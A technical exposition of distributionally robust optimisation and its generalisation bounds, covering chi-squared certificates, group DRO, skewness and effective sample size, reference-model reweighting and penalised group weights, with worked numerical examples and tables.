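Σ_i q_i ℓ_i = L̂ + Σ_i u_i (ℓ_i − L̂).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the square root of Σ u_i² times the square root of Σ (ℓ_i − L̂)². The first factor is at most √(2ρ)/m and the second is s√m, so

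worst-case loss ≤ L̂ + s·√(2ρ/m).

The two sides are equal when the changes are proportional to the losses' distances from their average, which gives

q_i = (1/m) · [1 + √(2ρ/m) · (ℓ_i − L̂)/s].

The opponent can use these weights as long as none is negative. If any are negative, the worst case is lower than the formula's value by at most 2Mρ/m, where M is the range of the loss.

If a model has a loss of 0.5 on 80 examples and 1.5 on another 20, its average loss is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With ρ = 2, the opponent gives each easy example 0.9 times the ordinary weight and each hard one 1.4 times. The worst-case loss is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 1.5 = 0.78, which matches 0.7 + 0.4 × √(4/100). A second model with a loss of 0.75 on every example has a higher average but a worst case of only 0.75, so DRO selects it. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, the first model's penalty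 falls from 0.08 to 0.008. Its worst-case loss is then 0.708, so DRO selects the first model instead.

This penalty has the same form as the one in the older empirical Bernstein bounds. In those bounds, the true loss is, with high probability, at most the training average plus a multiple of √(variance/m) plus a term of order 1/m. The average of m independent losses has a standard deviation of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of one loss, so the training average tends to be closer to the true loss when a model's losses vary less. One could minimise the average plus the variance term directly, but that sum is not convex in general, even when the loss is. DRO gets nearly the same penalty from a maximum over weighted averages of the losses, which is convex when the loss is because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

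### The certificate and its constants

Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a finite class of N models satisfies

L(θ) ≤ W(θ) + 11Mρ/(3m), with ρ = 9 log((6N + 2)/δ).

(This is their theorem specialised to finite classes. For an infinite class, N becomes the number of models needed to approximate all the others closely.) The robust solution then obeys a second inequality,

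L(θ_rob) ≤ min_θ { L(θ) + 2√(2ρ·Var(θ)/m) } + 19Mρ/(3m),

where Var(θ) is the true variance of the model's loss. The reasoning matches steps 2 and 3 above. The robust solution has the lowest worst-case loss, and for any one fixed model the average and variance in the sample are close to their true values.

Unlike in the covering argument, the bound here depends on the complexity of the class, which enters through ρ as log N. The coin guessers show why this dependence is necessary. The lucky guesser has zero loss on every flip, so the variance and the penalty are both zero. Only the last term, which contains log N, guards against choosing that person.

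The constants are large. The table gives the certificate for the first model in the example above (average loss 0.7, standard deviation 0.4), taking M = 1.5 and 95% confidence. It also gives the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss and adds M√(log(N/δ)/(2m)) to the average.

| Examples | DRO certificate, 1 model | Hoeffding, 1 model | DRO certificate, 1 million models | Hoeffding, 1 million models |
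|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.59 | 0.88 | 10.6 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.865 | 0.743 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.704 |

With 100 examples the certificate is useless, because it is at least 1.5, the largest possible loss. Hoeffding's bound is tighter in every row. Because of the factor of 9 in ρ, the DRO certificate can be tighter than Hoeffding's bound only if the standard deviation is below about a sixth of the range. The certificate is probably looser than it needs to be, since it held in every run of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, although they had set it for 95%.

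A second difficulty is that the certificate requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit because a model can give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions imposes a limit. If a language model with 50,000 possible tokens spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over them, the loss cannot exceed about 17.7. With M that large, the last term of the one-model certificate is about 0.30 even with 10,000 independent examples.

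### When the robust model learns faster than ERM

ERM's excess loss typically shrinks like 1/√m. The second inequality above gives DRO a rate closer to 1/m when some near-best model's loss has very small variance. ERM can also reach this rate, for instance when the best model's loss is zero. Zero loss implies zero variance, so DRO's condition is weaker than that one.

Duchi and Namkoong build an example, which they admit is contrived, where the robust solution does improve on ERM. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is occasionally 0 and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|, so the correct answer, θ = 0, has zero loss on every example. If the probability of a 0 is 1/√m, then in almost a third of large samples more than half the observations share the same non-zero value. ERM then answers 1 or −1, with an excess loss of 1/√m. The robust solution's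 excess loss is at most 45 log(m)/m, with probability at least 1 − 4/m. By my arithmetic, this bound is smaller than 1/√m only once m exceeds about 330,000.

For regression with absolute error, Duchi and Namkoong compare upper bounds instead. The leading term for ERM grows with both the noise and the range of possible predictions, while the leading term for DRO grows only with the noise. If that range is 100 times the noise level, the DRO term is about ten times smaller. ERM may still do as well in practice, since an upper bound can be loose.

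DRO can also do worse than ERM. In large samples, the two solutions have the same variance, but DRO's also has a bias of order √(ρ/m) towards parameters where the loss varies less. This bias disappears if the variance of the loss is flat around the best parameters, as it is for linear regression with Gaussian noise and a correct model. Otherwise, the bias increases the true loss by an amount proportional to ρ/m, so setting ρ too large makes the solution worse.

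### What the experiments test

Both pairs of researchers simulate a problem in which DRO should do well. The loss is half the squared distance from θ to a target v, plus a random linear term that vanishes at θ = v. The best model therefore has zero loss on every example, which is rare with real data. With 200 examples in five dimensions and strong noise, Zeng and Lam's MMD version had an excess loss below 10⁻²⁰, while ERM's was around 10. They picked the best radius from a list, but any sufficiently large radius gave about the same result. This follows from the covering argument, because once the ball contains the true distribution, the opponent cannot raise the best model's loss above zero.

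Duchi and Namkoong also classify 6,590 protein fragments by whether an HIV enzyme cuts them, which it does in 1,360 cases. They average over 50 random splits into training and test data:

| Test result | ERM | ρ = 100 | ρ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average logistic loss | 0.171 | 0.176 | 0.303 |
| Error, all examples (%) | 6.39 | 5.92 | 5.67 |
| Error, rare class (%) | 18.79 | 17.04 | 14.65 |
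| Error, common class (%) | 3.17 | 3.02 | 3.32 |

Errors fall on the rare class and rise only a little on the common class. But the average loss, which the theorems bound, rises steadily. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why errors fall while the loss rises. Results on news articles were similar. For the rarest of four categories, recall (the share of its articles that the classifier found) rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, while precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. With a still larger ρ, precision fell to 74.8%.

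These reweightings are much stronger than the theory suggests. For one model, 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the formula for q_i gives an example whose loss is two standard deviations above the average 19% more weight than usual. With the protein data and ρ = 10,000, it would give such an example almost five times its usual weight. The experiments are therefore evidence that giving hard examples more weight can help a rare class, but they provide little evidence about the certificate. With 50,960 features and about 5,900 training examples, the dimension-dependent version of the certificate does not apply, because it requires ρ to be at most m.

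### Subtracting a reference model's loss

The variance term is small only if the best model's loss varies little across examples, but real losses vary because some examples are harder than others. In *Model Steering*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduce the variance by subtracting a previously trained reference model's loss on each example from the loss of the model being trained. The opponent then reweights these excess losses within the same chi-squared ball. Wei, Lin and colleagues call this objective the DRRho risk.

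The bound follows by substitution. Put the difference ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ_ref) into the second inequality above in place of ℓ(θ). The reference model's true loss then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

L(θ_rob) ≤ min_θ { L(θ) + 2√(2ρ·Var(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ_ref))/m) } + a term of order Mρ/m.

(Wei and colleagues write the variance term without the factor of 2.) The last term doubles because a difference of two losses has twice the range, but the variance can be far smaller if both models have high losses on the same examples.

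In the 100-example case, suppose the reference model has a loss of 0.6 on the 80 easy examples and 1.7 on the 20 hard ones. The differences are −0.1 and −0.2, and their standard deviation is 0.04 instead of 0.4. With ρ = 2, the easy examples now get more weight than the hard ones (1.1 times their ordinary weight, against 0.6 times), because the model has already improved more on the hard ones. This weighting is better if the hard examples are mostly noise. But if the reference model's losses are unrelated to the new model's, subtracting them increases the variance, because the two variances add.

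Wei and colleagues draw a second conclusion for the case where the reference model belongs to the model class. Setting θ = θ_ref in the bound makes the variance term zero, so the new model's true loss is at most the reference model's plus a term of order 1/m. They infer that the new model needs only about √M₀ examples to match a reference model trained on M₀. That count leaves out the data used to train the reference model, and anyone who has the reference model can match it with no new examples by using it. The result therefore only limits how much worse than the reference model the new one can be, and the case for an improvement depends on the variance term. The bound also assumes that the reference model is fixed before the sample is drawn, which is not true if the two models share training data.

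Their experiments train CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. On 200,000 training pairs, the variance of the loss for images was 0.00726 without a reference model and 0.00449 with one. The figures for captions were similar. The variance fell by about 40%, but the bound depends on its square root, which fell by only a fifth to a quarter. With OpenAI's CLIP model as the reference, training on half the data roughly matched ordinary training on all of it. A weaker reference, trained on 9 million of the 12 million pairs, also helped. On 192 million pairs, the reference method reached 68.8% accuracy on a standard image test, compared with 67.4% without it and 63.3% for the reference model itself.

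These results are only loosely linked to the theorem. The experiments reweight the mismatched partners of each image or caption and use a KL penalty instead of a chi-squared ball. Wei and colleagues note that DoReMi, which also subtracts a reference loss, does not limit its weights, so their guarantee does not extend to it.

### Making the gap the definition of robustness

*Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) starts from a definition of robustness. A model is robust, with radius ε and measure L₀, if its average loss under every distribution within ε of the true distribution is within L₀ of the best achievable true loss. If the sample lies within ε of the true distribution, the model's training loss is by definition within L₀ of that optimum. Ordinary min-max DRO is the one-sided case, which limits only how far the loss can rise above the optimum.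 Because the optimum is a constant, minimising L₀ in this case is the same as minimising the worst-case loss.

This explains the purpose of min-max training, but it does not give a numerical bound, because the ball is centred on the unknown true distribution. When Wang and Wang centre it on the sample, the robustness measure gains an extra term, the difference between ERM's training loss and the best achievable true loss. Bounding such a difference is the original problem. Zeng and Lam, and Duchi and Namkoong, supply the statistical analysis that the definition does not include.

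Wang and Wang also use a standard inequality that involves no probability. For any model, the gap between training loss and true loss is at most the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution, times the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the example. The first factor measures how unrepresentative the data is, and the second how sensitive the model is to that. But this bound uses each model's own rate, whereas Zeng and Lam's needs only the best model's rate. The Wasserstein distance also still shrinks slowly with sample size in high dimensions.

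The radius remains the weak point in all of this work. Wang and Wang warn that a ball that is too small may not contain the true distribution, so that the worst case no longer bounds the true loss, and that a ball that is too large gives a bound far above the true loss. They suggest a relative measure, which allows the loss to rise in proportion to the distance from the sample. This removes the need to choose a radius, but turning the measure into a bound still requires an estimate of how far the sample is from the true distribution.

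## Deriving a bound when whole groups are reweighted

Reweighting single examples never produces the true distribution, but reweighting K known groups can. A test mixture is then a list of K weights, and if that list is in Λ, the uncertainty set contains the true distribution. A bound has to control only the K gaps between L_k(θ) and L̂_k(θ), but it must do so for every model and every λ in Λ.

### One bound per group

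The quickest route treats each group as a separate learning problem. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. A standard result for group k alone is that, with probability at least 1 − δ/K, every model satisfies L_k(θ) ≤ L̂_k(θ) + e_k, where

e_k = 2R_k + M·√(log(K/δ)/(2m_k)).

Here R_k measures the complexity of the model class on m_k examples, in a sense defined below. It is zero for a single model that we fix before seeing the data. Each of the K statements fails with probability at most δ/K, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying the statement for group k by λ_k and adding them up gives

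Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ) ≤ Σ_k λ_k L̂_k(θ) + Σ_k λ_k e_k.

This last step involves no probability. Once the K inequalities hold, the weighted one holds for every λ, including a λ that the opponent picks after seeing the losses. The right-hand side is linear in λ, so if Λ contains every mixture, its maximum puts all the weight on one group:

max_k L_k(θ) ≤ max_k {L̂_k(θ) + e_k}.

Mohri and colleagues give this bound in an appendix, and it is sufficient for the worst single group. Sagawa and colleagues add a correction C/√m_k to each group's loss. The bound also explains the form of this correction, which is e_k with an adjustable constant.

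Adding 9,000 web pages to the earlier 900 encyclopaedia articles and 100 court judgments gives m = 10,000. For one fixed model, with M = 1 and 95% confidence, e_k is 0.015 for the web pages, 0.048 for the articles and 0.143 for the judgments.

The bound is loose for a mixture because it adds up the errors as if every group's sample were misleading in the same direction. The groups are sampled independently, so a misleadingly easy set of judgments will often coincide with a misleadingly hard set of articles. A bound for mixtures should account for this partial cancellation.

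### What one example can change

The main theorem of Mohri and colleagues gets this cancellation by treating the whole sample as one object. Write L_λ(θ) for Σ_k λ_k L_k(θ) and L̂_λ(θ) for the same sum of training losses. Fix λ for now, and let Φ be the largest gap that any model in the class has:

Φ = max_θ {L_λ(θ) − L̂_λ(θ)}.

Suppose we replace one training example in group k with another from the same group. One of the m_k losses in L̂_k changes by at most M, so L̂_k changes by at most M/m_k and L̂_λ by at most λ_k M/m_k. This holds for every model, so Φ also changes by at most λ_k M/m_k.

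McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent examples that no single example can change by much. If replacing example i changes the function by at most c_i, the function exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ_i c_i²). In our case group k supplies m_k examples with c_i = λ_k M/m_k, so

Σ_i c_i² = Σ_k m_k · (λ_k M/m_k)² = M² · Σ_k λ_k²/m_k.

Setting the probability to δ and solving for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

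Φ ≤ E[Φ] + M·√(½ · log(1/δ) · Σ_k λ_k²/m_k).

### Skewness and effective sample size

For m examples from a single source, the sum in this formula would be 1/m. To see how much larger it is for a mixture, expand the chi-squared divergence of λ from the sample proportions:

Σ_k (λ_k − m_k/m)²/(m_k/m) = m·Σ_k λ_k²/m_k − 2·Σ_k λ_k + Σ_k m_k/m = m·Σ_k λ_k²/m_k − 1.

The last step uses the fact that both sets of weights sum to one. Therefore

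m·Σ_k λ_k²/m_k = 1 + χ²(λ, sample proportions) = s(λ),

which Mohri and colleagues call the skewness. The error term becomes M·√(s(λ)·log(1/δ)/(2m)), exactly what we would get from m/s(λ) examples of a single source. That number is the effective sample size. For one fixed model and one fixed λ, with M = 1 and 95% confidence, the three groups give:

| Group weights | Skewness | Effective sample size | Error term |
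|---|---|---|---|
| Sample proportions (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| Equal | 12.5 | 802 | 0.043 |
| All on the court judgments | 100 | 100 | 0.122 |

With equal weights, the 100 judgments account for 89% of the sum Σ_k λ_k²/m_k. Adding 100 judgments would raise the effective sample size from 802 to 1,446, while adding 10,000 web pages would raise it only to 806. The effective sample size is at most m_k/λ_k² for every group k, so with a third of the weight on 100 judgments it cannot exceed 900, however much data the other groups have.

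If Λ contains every mixture, the largest skewness is m/m_k for the smallest group, which is 100 here. (Both versions of the paper print 1/m_k, without the factor m.) Capping each group's weight at κ times its sample proportion limits the skewness to κ, because skewness is the λ-weighted average of the ratios of λ_k to m_k/m. Conditional value at risk at level α, measured from the sample proportions, therefore keeps at least αm effective examples. For groups of equal size, the cap of 1/(αK) that Nakakita and colleagues use limits the skewness to 1/α, however many groups there are.

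The same quantity appears in many analyses of weighted data. In *Best-Effort Adaptation*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) give each example its own weight q_i and interpret 1/Σ_i q_i² as the effective sample size, which equals m/s(λ) when q_i = λ_k/m_k. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) weights past observations of a changing process and uses McDiarmid's inequality to replace the number of observations with the effective number, adding a term for how far the process has drifted.

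The skewness term is not just a product of the proof, because skewness also affects the variance of L̂_λ(θ) for a fixed model. If the loss has variance σ_k² within group k, the variance of the weighted training loss is exactly Σ_k λ_k² σ_k²/m_k. When all the σ_k are equal to σ, that is σ²·s(λ)/m. A model that is wrong half the time has σ = 0.5, so with equal weights its weighted training error has a standard deviation of 0.018. The error term of 0.043 is about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.6 under a normal approximation, so the bound is not very loose for such a model. It is much looser if losses in the scarce group barely vary, because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range M.

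Mohri and colleagues support the skewness term with a lower bound from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* weights each example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. For groups, the variance of this ratio is s(λ) − 1. If the class contains a model whose loss is always 1, then with some fixed (though small) probability the gap for some model is at least √((s(λ) − 1)/(4m)). The always-wrong model has a gap in their setting because the number of examples from each group is random. In our setting the group sizes are known, so its weighted training loss is exactly 1 and the argument does not carry over. The variance formula above supports the skewness term without this argument.

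### Matching random signs

We still need to bound E[Φ], the expected value of the largest gap in the class. Any single model's gap is zero on average, but the largest of many gaps is usually positive, as in the example of the lucky coin guesser.

The standard way to bound E[Φ] imagines a second sample, the ghost sample, with the same number of examples from each group. The true loss L_λ(θ) is the expected loss on the ghost sample, and a maximum of averages is at most the average of the maxima. So, writing ℓ_{k,i}(θ) for the loss on example i of group k and ℓ′_{k,i}(θ) for the loss on its ghost,

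E[Φ] ≤ E[max_θ Σ_k (λ_k/m_k) · Σ_i (ℓ′_{k,i}(θ) − ℓ_{k,i}(θ))].

An example and its ghost come from the same group, so exchanging them leaves the probabilities unchanged and only flips the sign of one difference. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σ_{k,i}, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, without changing the expected value. Splitting the maximum into one part for each sample then gives two equal terms, and E[Φ] ≤ 2R(λ), where

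R(λ) = E[max_θ Σ_k (λ_k/m_k) · Σ_i σ_{k,i} ℓ_{k,i}(θ)].

This is the weighted Rademacher complexity. The proof in Mohri and colleagues' preprint omits the factor 2 at this step, although their theorem includes it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) writes out the ghost-sample argument for weighted examples.

R(λ) measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Suppose a coin toss gives each training example a plus or a minus, and we then search the class for a model with high losses on the pluses and low losses on the minuses. If the class contains only one model, there is nothing to choose between, so R(λ) = 0. If the class can produce every pattern of losses, it contains a model with a loss of M at every plus and 0 at every minus. Then R(λ) = M/2, and the bound allows a gap of M, which guarantees nothing. Networks that can memorise their training data come close to this extreme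 and need separate treatment.

Between the extremes, suppose the class produces only N different loss patterns on the sample. Let X_j be the signed sum for pattern j, and let r² be the largest sum of squared terms in any pattern. Then for any t > 0,

exp(t·E[max_j X_j]) ≤ E[Σ_j exp(t·X_j)] ≤ N·exp(t²r²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing t = √(2·log N)/r gives E[max_j X_j] ≤ r·√(2·log N), a result known as Massart's lemma. Each term is at most λ_k M/m_k, so r² is at most M²·s(λ)/m, by the same sum as before. Hence

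R(λ) ≤ M·√(2·s(λ)·log N/m).

For losses with two possible values, N is at most (em/d)^d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every pattern. The preprint's middle lines contain a stray division by m, but its final formula agrees with this one. The skewness therefore increases the complexity term as well as the confidence term. With d = 10 and M = 1, the bound on 2R(λ) for the three-group data is 0.25 at the sample proportions and 0.89 at equal weights, so this formula gives almost no guarantee at equal weights, even for a class this small.

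### From one mixture to all of them

So far we fixed λ before seeing the data, but the opponent chooses it afterwards. Λ usually contains infinitely many mixtures, so we cannot add up a failure probability for each.

The remedy is a cover, a finite list Λ_ε of mixtures from Λ such that every λ in Λ has a neighbour λ′ on the list with Σ_k |λ_k − λ′_k| ≤ ε. We apply the bound to each listed mixture with δ/|Λ_ε| in place of δ, where |Λ_ε| is the length of the list. Going from λ to λ′ moves at most ε/2 of the weight between groups, which changes any weighted average of losses between 0 and M by at most Mε/2. We make this change once for the true loss and once for the training loss, at a total cost of Mε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every λ in Λ then satisfy

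L_λ(θ) ≤ L̂_λ(θ) + 2R(λ′) + Mε + M·√(s(λ′)·log(|Λ_ε|/δ)/(2m)).

Mohri and colleagues state the theorem with λ in place of λ′ on the right. Strictly, that swap costs up to another Mε in the complexity term and a small amount in the last term. No correction is necessary for the worst case over Λ. If R(Λ) and s(Λ) are the largest complexity and skewness in the set, then

max_{λ∈Λ} L_λ(θ) ≤ max_{λ∈Λ} L̂_λ(θ) + 2R(Λ) + Mε + M·√(s(Λ)·log(|Λ_ε|/δ)/(2m)).

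With three groups, using all weights that are multiples of 1/300 gives 45,451 mixtures and ε of about 0.0044. At 95% confidence, this raises the logarithm in the bound from 3.0 to 13.7. The number of mixtures grows roughly like (1/ε)^(K−1), so its logarithm is nearly proportional to the number of groups, K. The per-group bound adds only log K.

The next table compares the total error terms of the two bounds, again with M = 1 and 95% confidence. The entries for a million models account for the choice of model by dividing δ by a million, which is simpler than using Rademacher complexity and gives a tighter bound here.

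| Group weights | One model, per-group bound | One model, cover | A million models, per-group bound | A million models, cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample proportions | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Equal | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| All on the court judgments | 0.143 | 0.266 | 0.299 | 0.375 |

The simple per-group bound is better in five of the six comparisons. The cover starts to help when the model class is rich, because the complexity of the models then outweighs the size of the cover. Even so, the gain is at most a factor of √K and vanishes when one group has all the weight, so the per-group bound is the better choice for a guarantee on the worst group. The theorem is more useful when Λ is a small region around the sample proportions, where the skewness stays low and the cover is small. Mohri and colleagues say that neither bound is always stronger and leave open whether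 another could improve on both.

Either bound can be too loose to confirm a real improvement. Mohri and colleagues test their method on census records, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with 413 people who hold doctorates in one group and 32,148 others in the second. Ordinary training predicts correctly for 69.6% of the doctorate holders and group DRO for 71.5%. For a single model fixed in advance, the per-group bound allows a gap of 6.7 points between training and true error on the smaller group, so the evidence for the 1.9-point gain comes from test results averaged over 50 runs. A model trained only on the 413 doctorate holders was right for 73.6% of that group but only 53.1% of everybody else.

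A cover gives no useful bound if every example is its own group. Awasthi and colleagues note that the logarithm of the cover's size then grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the error term never shrinks. Without using a cover, they prove a bound that holds for all example weights q within a distance of 1 from some reference weights, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences. One of the bound's terms is five times that distance, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is vacuous once the distance reaches 0.2, which corresponds to moving a tenth of the total weight. In the three-group example, equal weights lie 1.13 away from the sample proportions, outside the theorem's range. The bound therefore suits small adjustments to a trusted weighting, and group structure allows useful bounds for larger ones.

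### Repeating examples and collecting new ones

Suppose we give the three groups equal weights by resampling to a data set of 10,000 entries. Each court judgment then appears about 33 times. Replacing one original judgment changes all of its copies, which moves the average by about 33M/10,000, or λ_k M/m_k, as before. The effective sample size is therefore still 802, although we would compute a skewness of 1 if we treated the resampled entries as independent.

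Fresh data are different. If we draw m new examples with m_k = λ_k·m from each group, then

m·Σ_k λ_k²/m_k = m·Σ_k λ_k²/(λ_k·m) = Σ_k λ_k = 1.

When the sample proportions match λ, the skewness returns to 1 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000. For equal weights, this takes 3,333 examples of each kind, which means adding over 3,200 new court judgments. No other split of 10,000 examples does better for this λ, because the skewness is above 1 whenever the sample proportions differ from λ.

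However, the proportions have to match the λ of the test. If we collect equal amounts from each group and the opponent then puts all the weight on one group, the skewness is 3. Equal group sizes are still the best design against an opponent who may choose any mixture, because the largest value of m/m_k is at least K and equals K only when all the groups are the same size. For the same total of 10,000 examples, equal sizes raise the worst effective sample size from 100 to 3,333. When more data are available on demand, an algorithm can also adjust its sampling rates as λ changes while it solves the min-max problem.

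A training run that reads only part of a large pool of text never repeats data if it stays within the cap described earlier.

When the sample is fixed, the best training weights may stop short of the test mixture even if we know that mixture exactly. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, work this out for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their intercepts, a_0 and a_1. Let p be the training weight on group 1, with p_tr its share of the sample and p_te its share of the test mixture. For a large sample of n examples and d features, the expected squared error is approximately the noise variance σ², plus a bias term that is smallest at p = p_te, plus

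σ² · [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] · (d + 1)/n.

The expression in square brackets is the skewness. The best weight is

p* = (p_te + η·p_tr)/(1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1)/(n·(a_1 − a_0)²·p_tr·(1 − p_tr)).

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10% of them from group 1, with 50 coefficients to estimate, a noise variance of 1 and intercepts that differ by 1. If the test mixture is half and half, p* is 0.36, and the expected error above the noise is 0.357, compared with 0.389 at p = 0.5. With 100,000 examples, p* is 0.498. This supports penalising changes to the weights, with a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate.

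### What the bound takes for granted

The groups must be fixed before anyone looks at the training losses. If we formed them by clustering examples on which some model does badly, the examples in a group would no longer be an independent sample from one distribution. If some examples have the wrong group label, the bound still holds for the groups as labelled, though these may not be the groups one meant to protect. Sentences in one court judgment resemble each other and so are not independent, which means m_k should count judgments, not sentences.

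**A bounded loss.** M, the bound on the loss, multiplies every error term. With M = 17.7, as for the language model in the previous section, the error term at equal weights rises from 0.043 to 0.76. Using the variance of the losses, as the previous section's bounds do, can give a tighter bound. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of this kind, with the effective sample size in its leading term and a smaller correction that depends on the largest single weight.

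Weighting by known groups at least keeps the weights bounded, because an example from group k gets at most m/m_k times its ordinary weight. A few examples can therefore dominate training only if their group is tiny. When Cortes and colleagues instead weight individual examples by probability ratios, a few extreme points can dominate. In one of their simulations with normally distributed data, the training distribution was much narrower than the test distribution, and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples.

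The bound assumes that the test distribution is a permitted mixture of the training groups. For any other test distribution, it loosens in proportion to the distance from Λ. Suppose 5% of the test text is poetry, which none of the groups contains, and the rest is a permitted mixture. The distance is then up to 0.1, and with M = 17.7 the extra term is up to about 1.8. The argument used for the cover halves this term, but it is still larger than the whole error term above.

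This distance ignores whether the difference between the distributions affects the models' losses. A finer measure is the discrepancy, the largest difference between the losses that any one model in the class has on the two distributions. It is small if, for example, poetry is no harder to predict than the other text. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, use the discrepancy to ask when one group gains from the others' data. Up to constants, the bound on excess error is √(d/m_1) when training on the group's own m_1 examples, and √(d/m) plus the discrepancy between the group and the pool when training on all m examples. With d = 10, that is 0.32 for the court judgments alone and 0.03 plus the discrepancy for the pool, so pooling has the better bound if the discrepancy is below about 0.28. In their keyboard application,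 a user has hundreds of examples and the model class has a dimension in the millions, so the bound for local training is too large to be informative.

The group DRO bound contains no discrepancy term because it uses the same λ for the training loss and the true loss. The term appears when the training and test λ differ. *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses a bound of this kind, which contains both the weighted discrepancies between the sources and the target and √(Σ_k λ_k²/m_k). Putting nearly all the weight on the one source that resembles the target lowers the discrepancy term but raises the square-root term, because, as *Domain Aggregation Networks for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes, it reduces the effective sample size. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same discrepancy term, so a sharper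 proof could not remove it in general.

A test group that is absent from training needs a different assumption. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) starts, like the simple bound above, by requiring the training loss to be accurate in every training group at once. It then adds a second uniform convergence condition, which extends the result to unseen groups. The number of groups now acts as a second sample size, so three groups would give very little information about a fourth, however many examples each had.

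## Penalising the group weights and setting the penalty

The error term for a mixture grows with the square root of its skewness, so the bound guarantees little about mixtures far from the sample proportions. If Λ contains every mixture, training works to lower the loss on those distant mixtures anyway. Mohri and colleagues suggest limiting Λ to mixtures whose skewness is at most some number, and then turn the limit into a charge on the opponent:

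min_θ max_{λ ∈ Λ} { Σ_k λ_k L̂_k(θ) − μ · χ²(λ, sample proportions) }.

The subtracted term is a weight penalty with strength μ ≥ 0. The opponent can still move weight to a group with a high loss, but only does so while this raises the weighted loss by more than it raises the penalty term.

### A graded promise

Write V(θ) for the value of the inner maximum. It is the largest value over all permitted λ, so it is at least the value at any particular λ. Rearranging gives, for every λ in Λ,

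L̂_λ(θ) ≤ V(θ) + μ · χ²(λ, sample proportions).

This is plain algebra. To reach the true loss, we add the error term for that λ from the previous section, either Σ_k λ_k e_k or the version with the cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model and every λ in Λ then satisfy

L_λ(θ) ≤ V(θ) + μ · χ²(λ, sample proportions) + error(λ).

Training minimises V(θ), which lowers the right-hand side by the same amount for every mixture. The guarantee is strongest at the sample proportions and weakens as λ moves away from them.

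Suppose a model has a training loss of 0.2 on the 9,000 web pages, 0.5 on the 900 encyclopaedia articles and 0.9 on the 100 court judgments. With μ = 0.05, V(θ) is 0.293, and the opponent's best weights are 0.594, 0.329 and 0.077 (the next part derives both). For one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the promise looks like this:

| Test mixture | Training loss | V plus the charge | Per-group error term |
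|---|---|---|---|
| Sample proportions | 0.234 | 0.293 | 0.019 |
| The opponent's best weights | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.036 |
| Equal weights | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.069 |
| All on the court judgments | 0.900 | 5.243 | 0.143 |

The guarantee in the last row is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1. The training loss plus the error term is 1.04, so a bound computed directly from the training loss would be uninformative too. Anyone who has the trained model can use its training loss on a mixture in place of V plus the penalty, and that loss is never larger. The graded guarantee describes what training controls, but it is not the tightest bound available afterwards.

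The penalty therefore does not tighten the guarantee for the worst mixture. The error term for that mixture is unchanged, and training without a penalty already minimises the worst-group training loss, so penalised training can at best match it. Penalised training gives up protection against distant mixtures, for which the bound was already weak.

The penalty and the bound's error term have opposite effects on scarce groups. The error term has a plus sign, so an opponent who maximised the bound itself would put more weight on those groups. The correction that Sagawa and colleagues add to each group's loss, C/√m_k, has the same effect, while the penalty limits how much of the training depends on small samples. The correction and the penalty can be used together. Adding the per-group error terms to the three losses raises the judgments' penalised weight from 0.077 to 0.089.

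### Solving for the weights

At the opponent's maximum, moving a little weight from one group to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to λ_k must be the same for every group that has any weight. Write r_k for the reference weights, L_k for the training losses (dropping the hats) and L̄ for Σ_k r_k L_k. With the chi-squared penalty, the condition is that L_k − 2μ(λ_k − r_k)/r_k equals a constant. Because the weights sum to one, the constant is L̄, and

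λ_k = r_k · [1 + (L_k − L̄)/(2μ)].

This has the same form as the worst case in a chi-squared ball, where the coefficient on the loss difference depended on the radius. Here it is fixed at 1/(2μ). Substituting the weights back in gives

V = L̄ + Var/(4μ),

where Var is the variance of the group losses under the reference weights. The penalised objective is thus the average loss plus a charge for inequality between groups. In the example L̄ is 0.234, so the web pages get 0.66 times their reference weight, the articles 3.66 times and the judgments 7.66 times. The skewness is 2.2, which leaves about 4,600 effective examples out of 10,000.

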